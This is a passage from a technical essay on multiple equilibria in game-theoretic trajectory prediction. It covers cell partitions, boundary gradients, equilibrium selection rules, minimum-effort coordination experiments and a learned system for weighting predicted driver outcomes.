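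The pedestrians' extra division also creates a cell with no equilibrium. Suppose pedestrian 1 starts 10 metres from the crossing and pedestrian 2 starts 8 metres away, both prefer to walk at 1.4 metres per second, and the weight on preferred speed is 1. There are two local equilibria. In one, pedestrian 2 speeds up to 1.57 and crosses first while pedestrian 1 slows to 1.27. In the other, pedestrian 1 speeds up to 1.71 and crosses first while pedestrian 2 slows to 1.01. In the third cell, pedestrian 2 arrives first but pedestrian 1 walks faster. Its maximum, where both walk at about 1.46, is not an equilibrium because pedestrian 1 would gain by slowing down.

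Geiger and Straehle call such points "artificial" local equilibria and say that they occur rarely, but they may be common in on-ramp merging. There the cells correspond roughly to which car goes first and the time step at which the merging car changes lane. With the experimental weights, only the lateral-velocity penalty and the final lane-centre penalty affect a car's sideways motion within a cell. The best sideways path then runs straight from the car's current position almost to the centre of the new lane, crossing the lane marking at one particular step. In every cell with a different merge step, the best path has to touch the marking.

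If the cell requires an earlier merge than the drift would give, the solution is artificial, because the driver would get a smoother path and avoid one step of the closeness penalty by staying on the ramp one step longer. If the cell requires a later merge, the solution can be a true local equilibrium, but only because the utility jumps at the lane marking. Crossing sooner would suddenly add a closeness penalty that outweighs the tiny gain in smoothness. A forecast that assigns probabilities to many merge times therefore includes some solutions that are optimal only within their cells. Such a forecast may still be useful, but it has less support from game theory.

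A boundary solution can be a genuine equilibrium if a car is already at the edge of the road or the limit of its allowed movement, because no alternative lies beyond that boundary. When the boundary only separates two cells, one should check whether any agent gains by crossing it alone. If the potential ψ is smooth and still rises across the boundary, at least one agent does.

Cells may overlap and need not cover the whole action space, so Geiger and Straehle use "partition" loosely. If cells overlap, the solver can return the same equilibrium twice, and the two modes are then one. If cells leave part of the space uncovered, it can miss an equilibrium there. With the smooth penalty from earlier, 0.75/((a1 − a2)² + 1), and d = 0, the potential is concave only where |a1 − a2| exceeds about 0.26. Cells that start there still contain the maxima at |a1 − a2| = 0.47, but leave out the equilibrium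 in which the cars collide. To keep the potential concave for any penalty weight, however large, the cells would have to start at about 0.58. At a weight of 0.75, those cells exclude the true maxima, and the solver instead returns artificial ones on the cell boundaries at 0.58.

### Gradients at the boundary

A boundary solution also causes trouble in training. If the boundary has normal vector v, the gradient of ψ at the solution points straight out of the cell, so ∇ψ = λv for some multiplier λ. As long as λ is positive, a small change in θ leaves the solution on the boundary. Its derivative then satisfies

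H·(da*/dθ) + ∂(∇ψ)/∂θ = v·(dλ/dθ)

vᵀ·(da*/dθ) = 0.

The second equation restricts the solution to moving along the boundary. In their Lemma 2, Geiger and Straehle solve an equivalent system for a solution that lies on exactly one boundary, and they warn that the derivative is often zero.

At θ = 4 and d = 5 with driver 2 ahead, the boundary is a1 = a2, with normal (1, −1), and λ = d − θ = 1. Raising θ changes ∇ψ by (−1, 1) per unit, and raising d changes it by (1, −1). Both changes are perpendicular to the boundary, so they change λ but leave the solution at (0, 0). Moving both drivers' preferred positions forward by the same amount changes ∇ψ parallel to the boundary, so the solution moves along it.

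Now suppose that driver 2 went first in a recording, with a gap of 0.5. The model predicts a gap of 0 in that cell, so its error is 0.5, but the derivatives of that error with respect to θ and d are both zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves d unchanged, even though lowering it to about 1.28 would fit the gap exactly. At d = 3.9, gradient descent would lower d, because the gap there grows by roughly 0.11 per unit decrease in d.

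Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023), in *You Shall Pass*, prove a general version of this result for concave objectives on convex sets. Each additional active constraint removes a direction in which the solution can move, and the gradient is zero if the direction that would reduce the loss lies entirely among those removed. Training can then get stuck even though better parameters exist. To avoid this, they replace the objective with a squared distance to a predicted point and smooth the feasible set near the solution. This helps when only the quality of the decision matters, but in a game model, replacing the objective means giving up the utilities that make the prediction interpretable.

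The merge-time boundaries are probably less harmful. They restrict sideways motion at one time step, and the sideways and forward parts of the highway potential are separate within a cell, so these boundaries do not affect the derivative of a car's forward motion with respect to its desired velocity. A boundary where two cars are level, however, restricts forward motion directly, as in the two-driver example.

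### The number of cells

On a single lane, n cars can be in n! different orders, which is 24 for four cars and 3,628,800 for ten. At one millisecond per cell, solving the ten-car game in every order would take about an hour. Two lanes allow 120 arrangements of four cars at a single time step. The highway cells also specify the order separately at every step, so there are 2³⁵ cells, about 34 billion, for two cars on one lane over 35 steps. In all but two of these cells, the cars switch places by driving through each other.

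The current positions of the cars rule out most orders. If five cars on a ramp merge with five on the main lane and nobody overtakes within either group, there are 252 ways to interleave them. That is manageable, but the number grows exponentially with the size of the groups, and distinguishing merge times multiplies it further. Geiger and Straehle note that the number of local equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of agents in their scenarios, so a better solver would not remove the problem. They trained a neural network to choose which cells to solve, and tested the method with two cars.

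*Tactical Game-theoretic Decision-making with Homotopy Class Constraints* (Khayyat, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) avoids solving every cell. Each car follows a known path and chooses only its speed, and a binary variable records which car goes first wherever two paths conflict. Setting these variables activates linear collision constraints, so a standard mixed-integer solver can search all the passing orders. The solver uses branch and bound, which discards a whole group of orders once a bound shows that they are all worse than a solution already found. On roundabout scenes from recorded traffic, adding the passing-order variables cut computing time by 78% on average. The method is useful for finding the potential maximiser, but a forecaster who wants several modes has to solve for the other orders too.

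A planner can also rank the cells by a score that is quick to compute and solve only the most promising. In *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*, Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026) generate different routes for each robot and score every combination by path length, smoothness and crowding. One five-robot scene had 270 combinations. Across 100 simulations for each group size, the combination with the lowest game cost always ranked in the top 3 for three robots, the top 8 for four and the top 22 for five. With three robots, solving the top four combinations gave a mean completion time of 16.1 seconds, compared with 17.7 for a potential game that started from straight-line paths. Even with this filter, the total time per planning step rose from 22 milliseconds for three robots to over a second for six.

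*MultiNash-PF* (2024) uses sampling instead. It finds several local equilibria of constrained trajectory games with particle filtering, which maintains a population of random candidates.

### Partitions by topology

Geiger and Straehle relate their cells to the homotopy classes into which Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2012) divided pedestrians' joint trajectories in *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*. Two joint trajectories belong to the same class if one can be deformed continuously into the other without a collision, so two people passing each other on the left and the same two passing on the right are in different classes. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, describes the approach more fully.

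Kretzschmar and colleagues add up how far the arrow from one person to the other turns. The total is positive when the two people pass on the right and negative when they pass on the left. The totals for every pair of people, and for every person and obstacle, together identify the class. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Topological Invariance for Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Roh, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2020) applies topology to the modes of a forecast at junctions without signs or signals.

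Homotopy classes have the advantage of not depending on the utilities. They also avoid the artificial division by merge time, since merging a little sooner or later leaves the cars in the same class. But a class can contain more than one maximum. If driver 1 likes two parking spaces, both ahead of driver 2, the potential can have two peaks with the drivers in the same order. Kretzschmar and colleagues find the most likely trajectory in each class by gradient-based optimisation, and cite earlier experiments, not a proof, as evidence that this works. For pedestrians moving freely in two dimensions, the classes are generally not convex, so the proof for highway cells does not apply.

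A single trajectory per class also describes how people walk poorly. Kretzschmar and colleagues report that the 2012 method, which represented each class by its most likely trajectory during learning, gave too much weight to very unlikely classes. Their newer method instead samples many trajectories within each class. When ten people tried to tell recorded walking from simulations, they mistook 68% of the newer method's trajectories for human ones, compared with 40% for the 2012 method. A forecast that uses only the maximum of each cell has the same limitation as the 2012 method.

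### Partitions by basin of attraction

One can also divide the action space by where an adjustment process ends. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the process converges to it, so dividing by basins produces no artificial equilibria. In the two-driver game with θ = 4 and d below 4, gradient ascent never changes the order of the drivers, so its two basins match the two cells. At d = 5 there are still two cells but only one basin. If driver 2 starts ahead, the gap shrinks to zero, driver 1 moves in front, and the process ends at the true equilibrium.

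Basins are harder to use for computation, however. Their boundaries move with θ and may be curved, and finding which basin a point is in usually requires running the process. The basins also depend on which process is used. At d = 1, gradient ascent has two basins, but drivers who compare all their options can settle only with driver 1 ahead.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, weight each equilibrium by the volume of its basin, which is the probability of reaching it from a uniformly random start. They study replicator dynamics, in which agents gradually shift towards actions that do better than their current average. In the stag hunt, two hunters choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The two equilibria in which the hunters don't randomise have probabilities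 of about 0.74 and 0.26, and the one in which they do has a basin of zero volume. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) studies finite games and the expected basin sizes of their equilibria, ranked by potential.

For the two drivers, these weights can be badly misleading. If the starting positions are drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 and the process is gradient ascent, each order has probability one half for every d below 4. At d = 3.9 the drivers strongly prefer to have driver 1 in front, but driver 2 still has a probability of one half of going first. At d = 4 that probability drops to zero.

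## Choosing an equilibrium by rule, and what laboratory experiments show

Solving every cell gives a list of candidate outcomes but doesn't show which to expect. Game theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among equilibria using only the agents' utilities. Some delete fragile equilibria, but these rules keep both orders of the two drivers. Others rank the equilibria and usually pick one. When actions are continuous, the ranking rule with the most theoretical support is to choose the potential maximiser. In laboratory experiments, this rule has often correctly predicted the direction of people's choices, but those choices vary much more than it implies.

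### Strictness and trembling hands

An equilibrium is strict if every agent would lose by changing only its own action. At θ = 4 and d = 0.5, there is a strict Nash equilibrium for each order of the two drivers. With driver 1 ahead, the gap is about 1.27 and each driver's utility is −1.91. With driver 2 ahead, the gap is 0.77 and each driver's utility is −2.66.

Trembling-hand perfection, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975, requires each player's strategy to remain a best response under at least one pattern of small random mistakes by the others. Suppose two people each receive 1 if both say yes and nothing otherwise. Both saying no is a Nash equilibrium, because neither person can change the outcome alone. But if there is any chance that the other person says yes by mistake, saying yes is better, so this equilibrium is not perfect. In a game with finitely many actions, strict equilibria,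 in which any player who deviates alone does worse, are always perfect, because a small enough chance of mistakes cannot outweigh the loss from deviating.

With continuous actions, a small chance of mistakes shifts the best response slightly. If each driver has a 1% chance of landing at a random position between −10 and 10, both orders remain equilibria, with slightly different gaps. Neither rule removes the saddle in the earlier game with potential −a1² − a2² + 3a1a2, because the saddle is a strict equilibrium. For two-player games with finitely many actions, Milchtaich shows that the equilibria that pass the stability test described earlier are exactly the strict ones, so no strict equilibrium fails the test in those games.

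In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) note that the equilibria of coordination games are almost always strict, so the standard refinements eliminate none of them. Theorists therefore turned to rules that rank equilibria.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Selten proposed two such rankings in a 1988 book. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player does better in it. At d = 0.5, both drivers do better with driver 1 ahead, so payoff dominance selects that order. The rule works equally well for continuous and finite actions, but only if the players agree on which equilibrium is better. Suppose each driver also gains 1 unit of utility per metre of lead, as in some of the merging games mentioned earlier. Each driver then does better in front (driver 2's utility is −2.77 in front and −3.05 behind), so payoff dominance selects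 neither order.

Risk dominance compares equilibria by how much each player would lose by being the only one to deviate. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. A player who would lose a lot by deviating will stick with the equilibrium action even when fairly unsure what the other will do.

Goeree and Holt say there is no consensus on how to extend this rule to continuous actions. The difficulty is deciding which departures to count. If each driver may choose only between the positions they occupy in the two equilibria, either driver loses 1.69 by leaving the equilibrium with driver 1 ahead and 0.69 by leaving the other. If drivers can choose the best available position on the other side, the losses become 2.58 and 0.38. Very small moves cause almost no loss in either equilibrium. The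 first two comparisons both favour the equilibrium with driver 1 ahead, but in another game they might favour different equilibria.

The potential maximiser avoids this problem because every joint action has a potential, whatever the action sets are. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, it agrees with risk dominance. Here the rule selects the equilibrium with driver 1 ahead. At d = 0.5, the potential is −2.06 with driver 1 ahead and −3.07 with driver 2 ahead. At d = 1, the values are −1.72 and −3.78. Paying both drivers per metre of lead changes neither gap and adds the same amount to the potential at both equilibria, so the selection stays the same.

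Maximising the potential can, however, select an equilibrium that gives every player less than another equilibrium would. Milchtaich gives two games with the same potential, which is 3 at the joint action (T, L) and 1 at (B, R). In the first game, both players get 3 at (T, L) and 0 at (B, R). In the second, they get 0 at (T, L) and 1 at (B, R). Payoff dominance selects (T, L) in the first game and (B, R) in the second, while the potential maximiser is (T, L) in both. In both games, a player who deviates alone loses 3 from (T, L) and 1 from (B, R). Predicting with the potential therefore assumes that people respond to what they would lose by moving alone, and not to what the group would gain by moving together.

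### Noisy revision

In 1993, Lawrence Blume gave one reason to make that assumption, using a model of agents who keep revising their actions and sometimes err. At each step, one randomly chosen agent picks a new action a_i with probability proportional to exp(u_i(a_i, a_−i)/T), where a_−i is the other agents' current actions and T measures noise. The agent chooses almost at random when T is large and nearly always chooses a best response when T is small.

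In an exact potential game, the long-run distribution of joint actions under this process is proportional to exp(ψ/T). To see why, let a and b be two joint actions that differ only in agent i's action. If joint actions occur with frequencies proportional to exp(ψ/T), moves from a to b happen at a rate proportional to

exp(ψ(a)/T)·exp(u_i(b)/T)/Z

and moves from b to a happen at a rate proportional to

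exp(ψ(b)/T)·exp(u_i(a)/T)/Z.

Z makes the choice probabilities sum to 1 and depends only on the other agents' actions, so it is the same in both lines. The two rates are equal because u_i(b) − u_i(a) = ψ(b) − ψ(a). This holds for every move and its reverse, so the distribution does not change. As T falls towards zero, the distribution concentrates on the potential maximiser.

For the two drivers at d = 1, this process puts driver 1 ahead about 92% of the time when T = 1 and about 99% when T = 0.5. The heights of the two peaks alone would give 89% at T = 1. The share is higher because the peak with driver 1 ahead is also broader, so more joint actions near it have a high potential. With continuous actions, the process can therefore spend more time near a broad, low peak than near a narrow, high one unless the noise is small.

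These probabilities make more sense as a forecast than the rule alone. If the units are metres, d = 0.01 means the drivers' preferred positions are a centimetre apart, yet the rule still predicts with certainty that driver 1 goes first. The noisy process with T = 1 gives a probability of about 51% that driver 1 goes first.

The argument assumes that agents revise one at a time and react to what others are doing now, without anticipating what they will do next. It also assumes that the probability of a mistake falls exactly exponentially with the payoff lost, and that all agents have the same T. If one driver is noisier than the other, the rates above no longer balance, because each driver's choices depend on u_i divided by that driver's own T, so the shared penalty has a different weight for each driver.

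### Waiting times and other kinds of mistake

Even if all these assumptions hold, the long run may be too far away to matter. Suppose d = 0.1, T = 0.02 and driver 2 is ahead. In the long run, the odds are more than 20,000 to one in favour of driver 1 being ahead. But neither driver has a reason to change the order unless the other slips a long way first. Driver 2 would have to drop back from about 0.48 to 0.05 before driver 1 preferred to go in front. Slips that large reduce a driver's payoff so much that the order changes only about once in a few million revisions. Two drivers at an on-ramp have a few seconds, so they will almost certainly finish in the order they started. The wait is much shorter when the drivers' preferred positions are further apart. At d = 0.5 and the same noise, driver 2 has to slip back by only about 0.14, which lowers its payoff by about 0.03, and driver 1 usually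 takes the lead within a few dozen revisions.

The process has much more time to work if it describes a whole population of drivers gradually settling on a convention. But if each driver meets all the others at random, one driver's mistake barely changes what the rest should do. A sizeable fraction of the population has to err at about the same time to change the convention, and the wait for that grows exponentially with the size of the population.

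The choice of noise model also matters. Many evolutionary models assume that all mistakes are equally likely, however much they reduce a player's payoff. Suppose that at d = 0.5 the drivers nearly always play best responses but occasionally land at a random position between −2 and 2. If driver 2 slips to a position between 0.25 and 0.75 and driver 1 reacts before driver 2 corrects the slip, driver 1 drops far enough back that driver 2 prefers to stay in front. If driver 2 slips anywhere else and driver 1 reacts first, driver 1 ends up ahead. By symmetry, the slips by driver 1 that put driver 2 in front are those between −0.75 and −0.25.

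Since each of these intervals covers an eighth of the range, driver 2 is ahead 12.5% of the time, no matter how rare slips are. If slips can land anywhere between −10 and 10, the share is 2.5%. Under Blume's process, this share would shrink to zero as the noise vanished. The prediction therefore depends on how people make mistakes, and a modeller usually knows less about that than about the utilities.

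### Robustness to uncertainty about utilities

A second argument for the potential maximiser starts from the fact that a modeller's utilities are never exactly right for everybody. Most drivers may have the utilities in the model, while a few are determined to go first. Even a driver with ordinary utilities then has to consider whether the other driver is one of these few, and whether the other driver suspects the same of them. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris showed in 1997 that such doubts can overturn an equilibrium even when they are very unlikely to be justified.

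An equilibrium is robust if every game in which the modelled utilities apply with probability close to 1 has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same behaviour. *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria* (Morris and Ui, 2002) compares this with trembling-hand perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive only some small perturbation. A robust equilibrium must survive all of them, including those in which the agents' departures from the model are strongly correlated. Some games with a single, strict Nash equilibrium have no robust equilibrium.

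Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, proved that in a finite game with an exact potential, a unique potential maximiser is robust when each exceptional agent has one action that is best for it whatever the others do. Let ε be the probability that at least one agent is exceptional. If the exceptional agents play those actions and the ordinary agents' strategies maximise the expected potential, no ordinary agent can gain by changing strategy alone, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

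Write G* for the highest potential in the game, G′ for the second highest and G″ for the lowest. If all ordinary agents simply played their part of the maximiser, the expected potential would be at least (1 − ε)G* + εG″. The equilibrium must do at least as well. But if it produces the maximiser with probability p, its expected potential is at most pG* + (1 − p)G′. Combining the two gives

p ≥ 1 − ε(G* − G″)/(G* − G′).

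If each driver can choose only between the two equilibrium positions at d = 0.5, the four potentials are −2.06, −3.07, −3.75 and −3.75. With a 1% chance of an exceptional driver, there is still an equilibrium in which the drivers take the modelled positions, with driver 1 going first, at least 98.3% of the time.

The theorem covers only finite action sets, and its guarantee weakens as the grid of positions gets finer, because the second-highest potential approaches the highest. The same inequality still works for predicting only the order of the cars, with G′ redefined as the highest potential when driver 2 is ahead or level. On a fine grid from −2 to 2, with a 1% chance of an exceptional driver, there is still an equilibrium in which driver 1 is ahead at least about 90% of the time.

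Robustness only guarantees that the nearby game has such an equilibrium, and the agents may still play a different one. Ui also warns that the potential maximiser need not be the only robust equilibrium. It is the only one in the two-position game, where each driver wants to play their part of the equilibrium with driver 1 ahead if they think the other will do so with probability above 0.29. Kajii and Morris show that no other equilibrium is robust when these thresholds sum to less than 1 across the players.

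A model's utilities can be wrong for exceptional drivers, but utilities that are slightly wrong for everyone are probably more common. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Strict robustness to incomplete information*, allow for both kinds of error. They prove a similar result for a broader kind of potential, provided that the game or the potential is supermodular, meaning that an increase in one agent's action makes the others more inclined to increase theirs.

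### The minimum-effort game

Most laboratory evidence on these rules comes from one game. Each of n players chooses an effort a_i, and each receives the lowest effort in the group minus the cost of their own:

u_i = min(a_1, …, a_n) − c·a_i.

This resembles the earlier example of two people whose shared task advances at the pace of the slower one. If c is between 0 and 1, every common effort level is a strict equilibrium. Raising one's own effort reduces one's payoff by c per unit without raising the minimum, while lowering it adds c per unit but reduces the minimum by a full unit. Small trembles don't change these incentives, so requiring strictness or perfection rules out none of the common effort levels. Payoff dominance always selects the highest.

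The minimum is a common term and the cost is an own term, so the potential is

ψ = min(a_1, …, a_n) − c(a_1 + … + a_n).

At a common effort e, the potential equals e(1 − nc). It is highest at the greatest possible effort if c is below 1/n, and at the lowest possible effort if c is above 1/n. The number of players matters because the potential includes every player's cost but includes the benefit only once. When nc equals 1, all common efforts have the same potential and the rule makes no prediction.

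*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment. Subjects chose whole-number efforts from 1 to 7. In the main treatment, with groups of 14 to 16, each unit of effort cost a subject half of what each unit of the group's minimum effort paid, so nc was between 7 and 8. By the last round, more than three quarters of subjects chose 1, the effort level in the equilibrium that is worst for everyone. When effort was free, 96% ended at 7. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) observes that subjects systematically favoured some strict equilibria over others, which the traditional refinements cannot explain.

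The potential maximiser correctly predicts behaviour in both treatments, as Monderer and Shapley pointed out in 1996. They offered no explanation and said that this might be a coincidence. Their caution was reasonable, because the treatment with free effort is an easy test. Choosing 7 can never lower a player's payoff when effort costs nothing, so most theories would predict it. Only the main treatment counts against payoff dominance. Because nc is far above 1 in that treatment, the result gives little evidence about whether behaviour changes at nc = 1.

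Van Huyck and colleagues also had subjects play in pairs at the original cost, which makes nc exactly 1. Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, reports that efforts drifted without a clear trend, with a median of 5, when partners changed every round, and that 90% of subjects reached 7 when partners stayed together. The potential is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from something the potential omits, presumably the chance to build trust with the same person.

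### Changing only the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt ran a cleaner test, in which pairs of students chose efforts between 110 and 170, with fractions allowed. Each student earned the lower of the two efforts, in cents, minus c times their own effort. Three sessions had c = 1/4 and three had c = 3/4, on either side of the threshold of 1/2. Each session had ten students, who played ten rounds with randomly changing partners. The best response is to match one's partner at both values of c, so theories in which people best-respond to what they last saw predict no difference in effort between them.

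First-round choices averaged near the middle of the range in both treatments. By the fifth round the two treatments had clearly separated. In the last three rounds, efforts averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. Every low-cost choice was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every high-cost choice was below it. In two further sessions of twenty rounds, efforts did not keep drifting to the ends of the range.

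So the potential maximiser predicted the direction correctly. But its predicted choices were off by 11 cents in one treatment and 16 in the other, because it predicts that everyone chooses exactly 170 or 110.

The threshold may also help explain an older finding by Knez and Camerer. In their experiments with c = 1/2, coordination worsened most sharply when groups grew from two players to three. They suggested that a third player makes it harder to form beliefs about others' beliefs, but adding that player also raises nc from 1 to 1.5. When Goeree and Holt tried groups of three, average effort fell at c = 1/2 and rose at c = 1/10, where nc is 0.3. They ran just one session at each cost, but the results show that three players could coordinate well when the cost of effort was low.

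### Logit equilibrium and stochastic potential

A better forecast has to include the noise in people's choices. In a logit equilibrium, each player's choices follow a probability distribution whose density at each action is proportional to exp(expected payoff/μ), where μ measures how noisy people are. The expected payoff is computed from the other players' distributions, which are equally noisy. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995.

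For two players in the minimum-effort game, let F(e) be the probability that a player's effort is below e, and f(e) its density. A small increase in effort at e raises the minimum only if the partner's effort is higher, which has probability 1 − F(e), and it always costs c. The equilibrium condition is therefore

μf′(e) = f(e)·(1 − F(e) − c).

The density rises where extra effort increases the expected payoff and falls where it reduces it. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, prove that this game has only one logit equilibrium for each noise level μ, despite its continuum of Nash equilibria. Equilibrium efforts fall as the cost of effort or the number of players rises. The equilibrium also maximises what they call the stochastic potential, which is the expected potential plus μ times the entropy of the players' distributions. Entropy measures how spread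 out a distribution is, so the second term is larger when play is more random. As μ falls to zero, that term disappears and the outcome approaches the ordinary potential maximiser.

*Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, by Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), describes how people might reach a logit equilibrium. Each player keeps adjusting their action in the direction that raises their expected payoff, subject to random shocks. In a potential game, the stochastic potential rises throughout this process, and the process settles at a logit equilibrium.

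The players in this model respond to the overall distribution of others' choices, which suits experiments with changing partners. Two drivers at an on-ramp instead respond to each other's actual positions. In Blume's process, driver 1 tends to be in front when driver 2 is behind. In a logit equilibrium the drivers choose independently, so at d = 0, if the equilibrium treats both drivers alike, they would try to occupy nearly the same position far too often.

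Goeree and Holt estimated μ at 7.4 from the last three rounds of their two-player sessions. This means that an effort with an expected payoff 7.4 cents lower is about 37% as likely. They then used the same value to predict behaviour in new games, including one where the middle of three efforts replaces the minimum:

| Game | Effort cost | Average effort, last three rounds | Logit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
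| Minimum, two players | 0.25 | 159 | 154 |
| Minimum, two players | 0.75 | 126 | 126 |
| Median, three players | 0.1 | 157 | 150 |
| Median, three players | 0.4 | 136 and 138 | 140 |
| Median, three players | 0.6 | 113 | 130 |

The first two rows only show how well the model fits the data used to estimate μ. The other rows are real predictions, which get the ranking right but understate how far efforts move towards the extremes. The model also understated this movement with three players and the minimum rule at c = 1/10, where it predicted an average of 154 but everyone settled at the upper limit after round 7. Noise seems to fade once a group has found a clear pattern, and a model with a constant μ cannot reproduce that.

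It also cannot explain why sessions with identical rules ended differently. The three high-cost sessions averaged 131, 112 and 135. In the session that averaged 112, early choices were already more extreme, and later choices moved further towards the bottom.

The median game also shows a problem with the potential maximiser. At c = 0.4, the potential is highest when two players choose 170 and the third chooses 110, because the third player's effort does not affect the median. Subjects with changing, anonymous partners had no way to decide who should choose 110. They chose more or less independently, and in the last three rounds about two thirds of choices were within 10 of either end of the range. Two equally placed drivers have the same difficulty.

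### When small noise leads to the efficient equilibrium

In the minimum-effort game, choosing one unit too much always costs c, however small the excess is in total. Yi examines what happens if the penalty is quadratic instead, so that

u_i = A·m − B(m − a_i)²

where m is the minimum effort and A and B are positive. Every common effort is still a strict equilibrium. But as noise vanishes, the logit equilibrium now approaches the highest common effort, whatever the number of players.

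This happens because slightly too much effort now barely reduces a player's payoff. Suppose two players are both at effort e. A player who goes s too high loses Bs², while one who goes s too low loses As. If s is small, the first loss is much smaller than the second, so players who are slightly unsure of each other prefer to err upwards, and efforts rise to the maximum.

If efforts can only change in steps of s, risk dominance favours the higher of two neighbouring efforts only when s is below A/B. A coarse grid can therefore favour low effort in a game where continuous choice favours high effort. This game has no exact potential, because when the player with the higher effort raises it further, that player's payoff changes but the other's does not. Knowing the set of equilibria, or even which small deviations lower a player's payoff, is evidently not enough to predict which equilibrium noisy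 players will approach.

Experimental support for this prediction is mixed. In a 1991 study by Van Huyck and colleagues, groups of nine played a median version of the game with a quadratic penalty and coarse steps between choices. They stayed at their initial median, which was usually inefficient. In a later study with 101 effort levels, groups behaved in several different ways. Two of ten seven-person groups were converging to the efficient outcome, even though two low choices were enough to reduce everyone's payoff.

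### Group identity

Payoffs in an experiment are sums of money, but the potential depends on what people actually care about. Chen and Chen (2011), in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, suppose that each player puts weight α on the average payoff of the others and 1 − α on their own. The others' costs depend only on the others' actions, so they drop out of the player's incentives. What remains is the shared minimum and a smaller own cost, and the potential becomes

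ψ = min(a_1, …, a_n) − c(1 − α)(a_1 + … + a_n).

The threshold for c rises from 1/n to 1/[n(1 − α)]. With two players and c = 0.75, the potential maximiser switches from the lowest effort to the highest once α exceeds 1/3.

To test this, Chen and Chen used Goeree and Holt's high-cost game with 216 subjects in 18 sessions of 50 rounds. In some sessions, subjects only drew a coloured card that put them in a red or a green group. In others, they also worked with their group through an online chat to identify the painters of two pictures. Subjects played with members of either their own group or the other group. Control sessions had no groups.

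Drawing a card made no significant difference. After the joint task, subjects matched within their own group chose efforts about 24 higher than the controls, and all three of these sessions moved towards 170. Being matched with the other group after the task had no significant effect. First-round choices in the successful sessions did not differ significantly from those of the controls, so the effect built up as subjects played.

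Chen and Chen acknowledge a possible confound. Subjects matched within their group met only five different partners, compared with eleven in the control sessions, and meeting the same people more often may itself make people more generous.

They also estimated α by fitting a learning model to each session. The estimates averaged 0.83 in the three successful sessions, well above the threshold. But in the three control sessions, whose subjects had solved the painting problem alone, the estimates were 0.87, 0.07 and 0 under the same rules. The fitted α therefore partly reflects how each session ended. Someone who knew only the rules and payoffs could not have predicted which of the control sessions would reach high effort, although a record of the early rounds might have helped.

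## Learning from data which equilibrium will be played

The selection rules in the previous section use only the agents' utilities. A forecaster watching a motorway also knows how the cars have moved over the last few seconds, and may have recordings of how similar encounters ended. Geiger and Straehle use both in their trajectory game learner, which infers each driver's utility from recent motion and learns from recordings which equilibria to expect. In a small test on highway merges, it mostly matched or beat purely learned predictors from 2018 and 2019. Learned predictors have since become much better. In 2025 and 2026, the clearest gains from adding a game have come in planning a car's own moves through difficult traffic.

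### From recent motion to weighted outcomes

The system takes the recent positions of all the cars as input and returns several joint trajectories, each with a probability. It has four main parts.

The first is a neural network that maps recent motion to the parameters θ of the utilities, such as each driver's desired velocity, except for the weight on closeness, which the system learns as a single value for all scenes. A second network maps the same motion to a short list of cells from the partition described earlier, for example by computing a probability for every cell and keeping the few most probable. A solver then finds the joint action with the highest potential in each of those cells. A third network assigns a probability to each solution. Its inputs can include θ, the solutions and each driver's utility under them.

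In the two-driver game, suppose recent motion suggests that θ = 4 and d = 0.5. The solver then returns one solution for each order, with a potential of −2.06 when driver 1 is ahead and −3.07 when driver 2 is ahead. A very simple version of the third network would be

P(driver 1 ahead) = 1/(1 + exp(−b − βΔ))

where Δ is the potential with driver 1 ahead minus the potential with driver 2 ahead. If b is zero and β is very large, this is the potential-maximiser rule. If both are zero, it is a coin toss. The constant b can represent a convention that the utilities omit, such as priority for the car already on the main lane.

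If driver 1 went first in 73 of 100 recorded encounters at d = 0.5, and b is fixed at zero, the best fit is β ≈ 0.98, which predicts that driver 1 goes first 88% of the time at d = 1. Setting b = 0.99 and β = 0 fits the same recordings equally well but predicts 73% at d = 1. Distinguishing a convention (b) from a response to the potential (β) therefore requires encounters at several values of d.

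### Training the cell-choosing network

The second network needs separate training because it outputs a list of cells. A small change in the network's weights usually leaves the list, and therefore the prediction error, unchanged, so the error's derivative is zero.

Suppose that at d = 1 a recording has driver 2 ahead by 0.59, exactly as in the local equilibrium for that order. If the network keeps only the cell for the opposite order, the solver puts driver 1 at 0.79 and driver 2 at −0.79, so each position is off by about 1.09. Small changes to the network's scores don't change this error until the correct cell has the highest score, when the error drops to zero. Until then the gradient is zero, so gradient descent cannot improve the scores.

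The error has a derivative in θ, but following it would make the model worse. When the model predicts the wrong car going first, the easiest way to reduce the error is to move the two cars closer together, so training would lower the penalty for closeness. The fitted model would then imply that the drivers don't mind being close, although the error came from the predicted order.

Geiger and Straehle can avoid this because every recording shows which cell the drivers ended up in. They first train the second network as an ordinary classifier with that cell as the correct answer. They then freeze this network and train the other parts on the mean absolute error of the trajectories, using implicit differentiation to compute the solver's derivatives. They therefore call the system "end-to-end trainable" but not end-to-end differentiable.

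Separate training is also much faster, because the classifier can learn without running the solver. In the experiments, the classifier learned a reliable signal, but the preference network was harder to train and often began to overfit before the parameters shared by all scenes had converged.

### Refinement or classification?

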